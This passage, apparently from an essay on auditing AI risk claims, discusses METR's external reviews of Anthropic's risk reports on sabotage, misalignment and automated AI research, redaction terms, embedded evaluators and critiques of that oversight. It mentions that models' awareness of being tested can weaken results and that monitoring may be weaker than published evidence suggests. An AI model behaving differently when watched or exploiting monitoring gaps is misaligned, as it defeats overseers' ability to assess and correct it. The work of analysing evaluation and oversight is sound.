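Advocates don't set prices or release products, so a regulator has less of their conduct to examine. It can still see which systems they spend their limited money and time opposing. If a group states a prior of 0.10 for each of twenty systems but campaigns against only one, it may actually consider the other nineteen less dangerous, or it may think only one campaign can succeed.

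### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can look for misstatement without waiting for outcomes, by checking whether the evidence supports the stated risk. METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic. In March 2026, it found that a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 presented most of its evidence clearly, but warned that models' awareness of being tested could weaken the results (METR, 2026). In May, it found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). Each time, METR reviewed both an original and a revised text and expected Anthropic to update the public version accordingly, so its reviews could change the wording of a risk claim even though it had no power to reject the claim.

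Anthropic mostly states these risks in words. For example, the contents page of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. "Very unlikely" could describe a probability on either side of a regulator's cut-off.

Comparing successive reports is still informative. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its safety filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company that wanted to understate its risks would have preferred not to publish either change, though one that expected outside reviewers to find the gap would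 have had good reason to disclose it first.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mostly for a different reason. The models' limited capabilities reassured them more than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training did. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

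That difference matters for the next decision. If a system is safe because its abilities are limited, that is no reason to think a more capable one will be safe, whereas effective safeguards might still work on the new system. A regulator that recorded only the agreed rating of "low" would miss this, so it should ask a reviewer to assess each main step of the argument separately, as well as the conclusion.

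Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. If, to use invented figures, reviewers would endorse a "low" rating for 95% of the systems that deserve it and 60% of those that don't, an endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.63, compared with 0.1 for the clean test in the running example. Agreement between a developer and a reviewer is strong evidence only if the reviewer would probably have disagreed had the risk been high.

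The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Some of the withheld examples made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But a reviewer that knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start, and readers can't tell whether it did.

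### Evaluators inside the company

The terms of access have since become more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic says evaluators need relevant expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

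More access led to a sharper disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Two parties can therefore agree about the overall risk and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

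Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than it had under the terms it announced in October. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

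Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In her view, companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so producing concrete evidence matters more than certifying those claims. Publication would also let other scientists judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. Her argument applies to advocates' numbers too, because a regulator can't check an advocate's prior of 0.10 any more easily than a company's prior of 0.0001 if neither explains what evidence would change it.

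Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervision in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that such ties would often disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. None of this shows that METR's conclusions are wrong, but an incentive audit should include it. METR has a reason to be gentle with companies because it needs their cooperation. Incentives can also favour finding danger, as when an evaluator's funding depends on concern about AI risk.

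The record of bank supervision is mixed. German supervisors had legal powers and approved every internal model before banks could use it, yet the approved models still underestimated defaults for years. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that reported risk fell further in countries where supervisors oversaw many banks with internal models. Six people with good access may understand one AI developer well, but a regulator that wanted to understand every large developer equally well would need many more people, and would have to give them powers that the developers couldn't revoke.

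No comparable outside body reviews the numbers that advocates state. A reviewer could check whether an advocate's prior follows from the advocate's model of how a system might cause harm, and whether it changes when the evidence does. But most advocates have no internal logs or unpublished test results to inspect, so the reviewer would have only their arguments and past forecasts. That would make it harder to tell an exaggerated prior from a sincere one.
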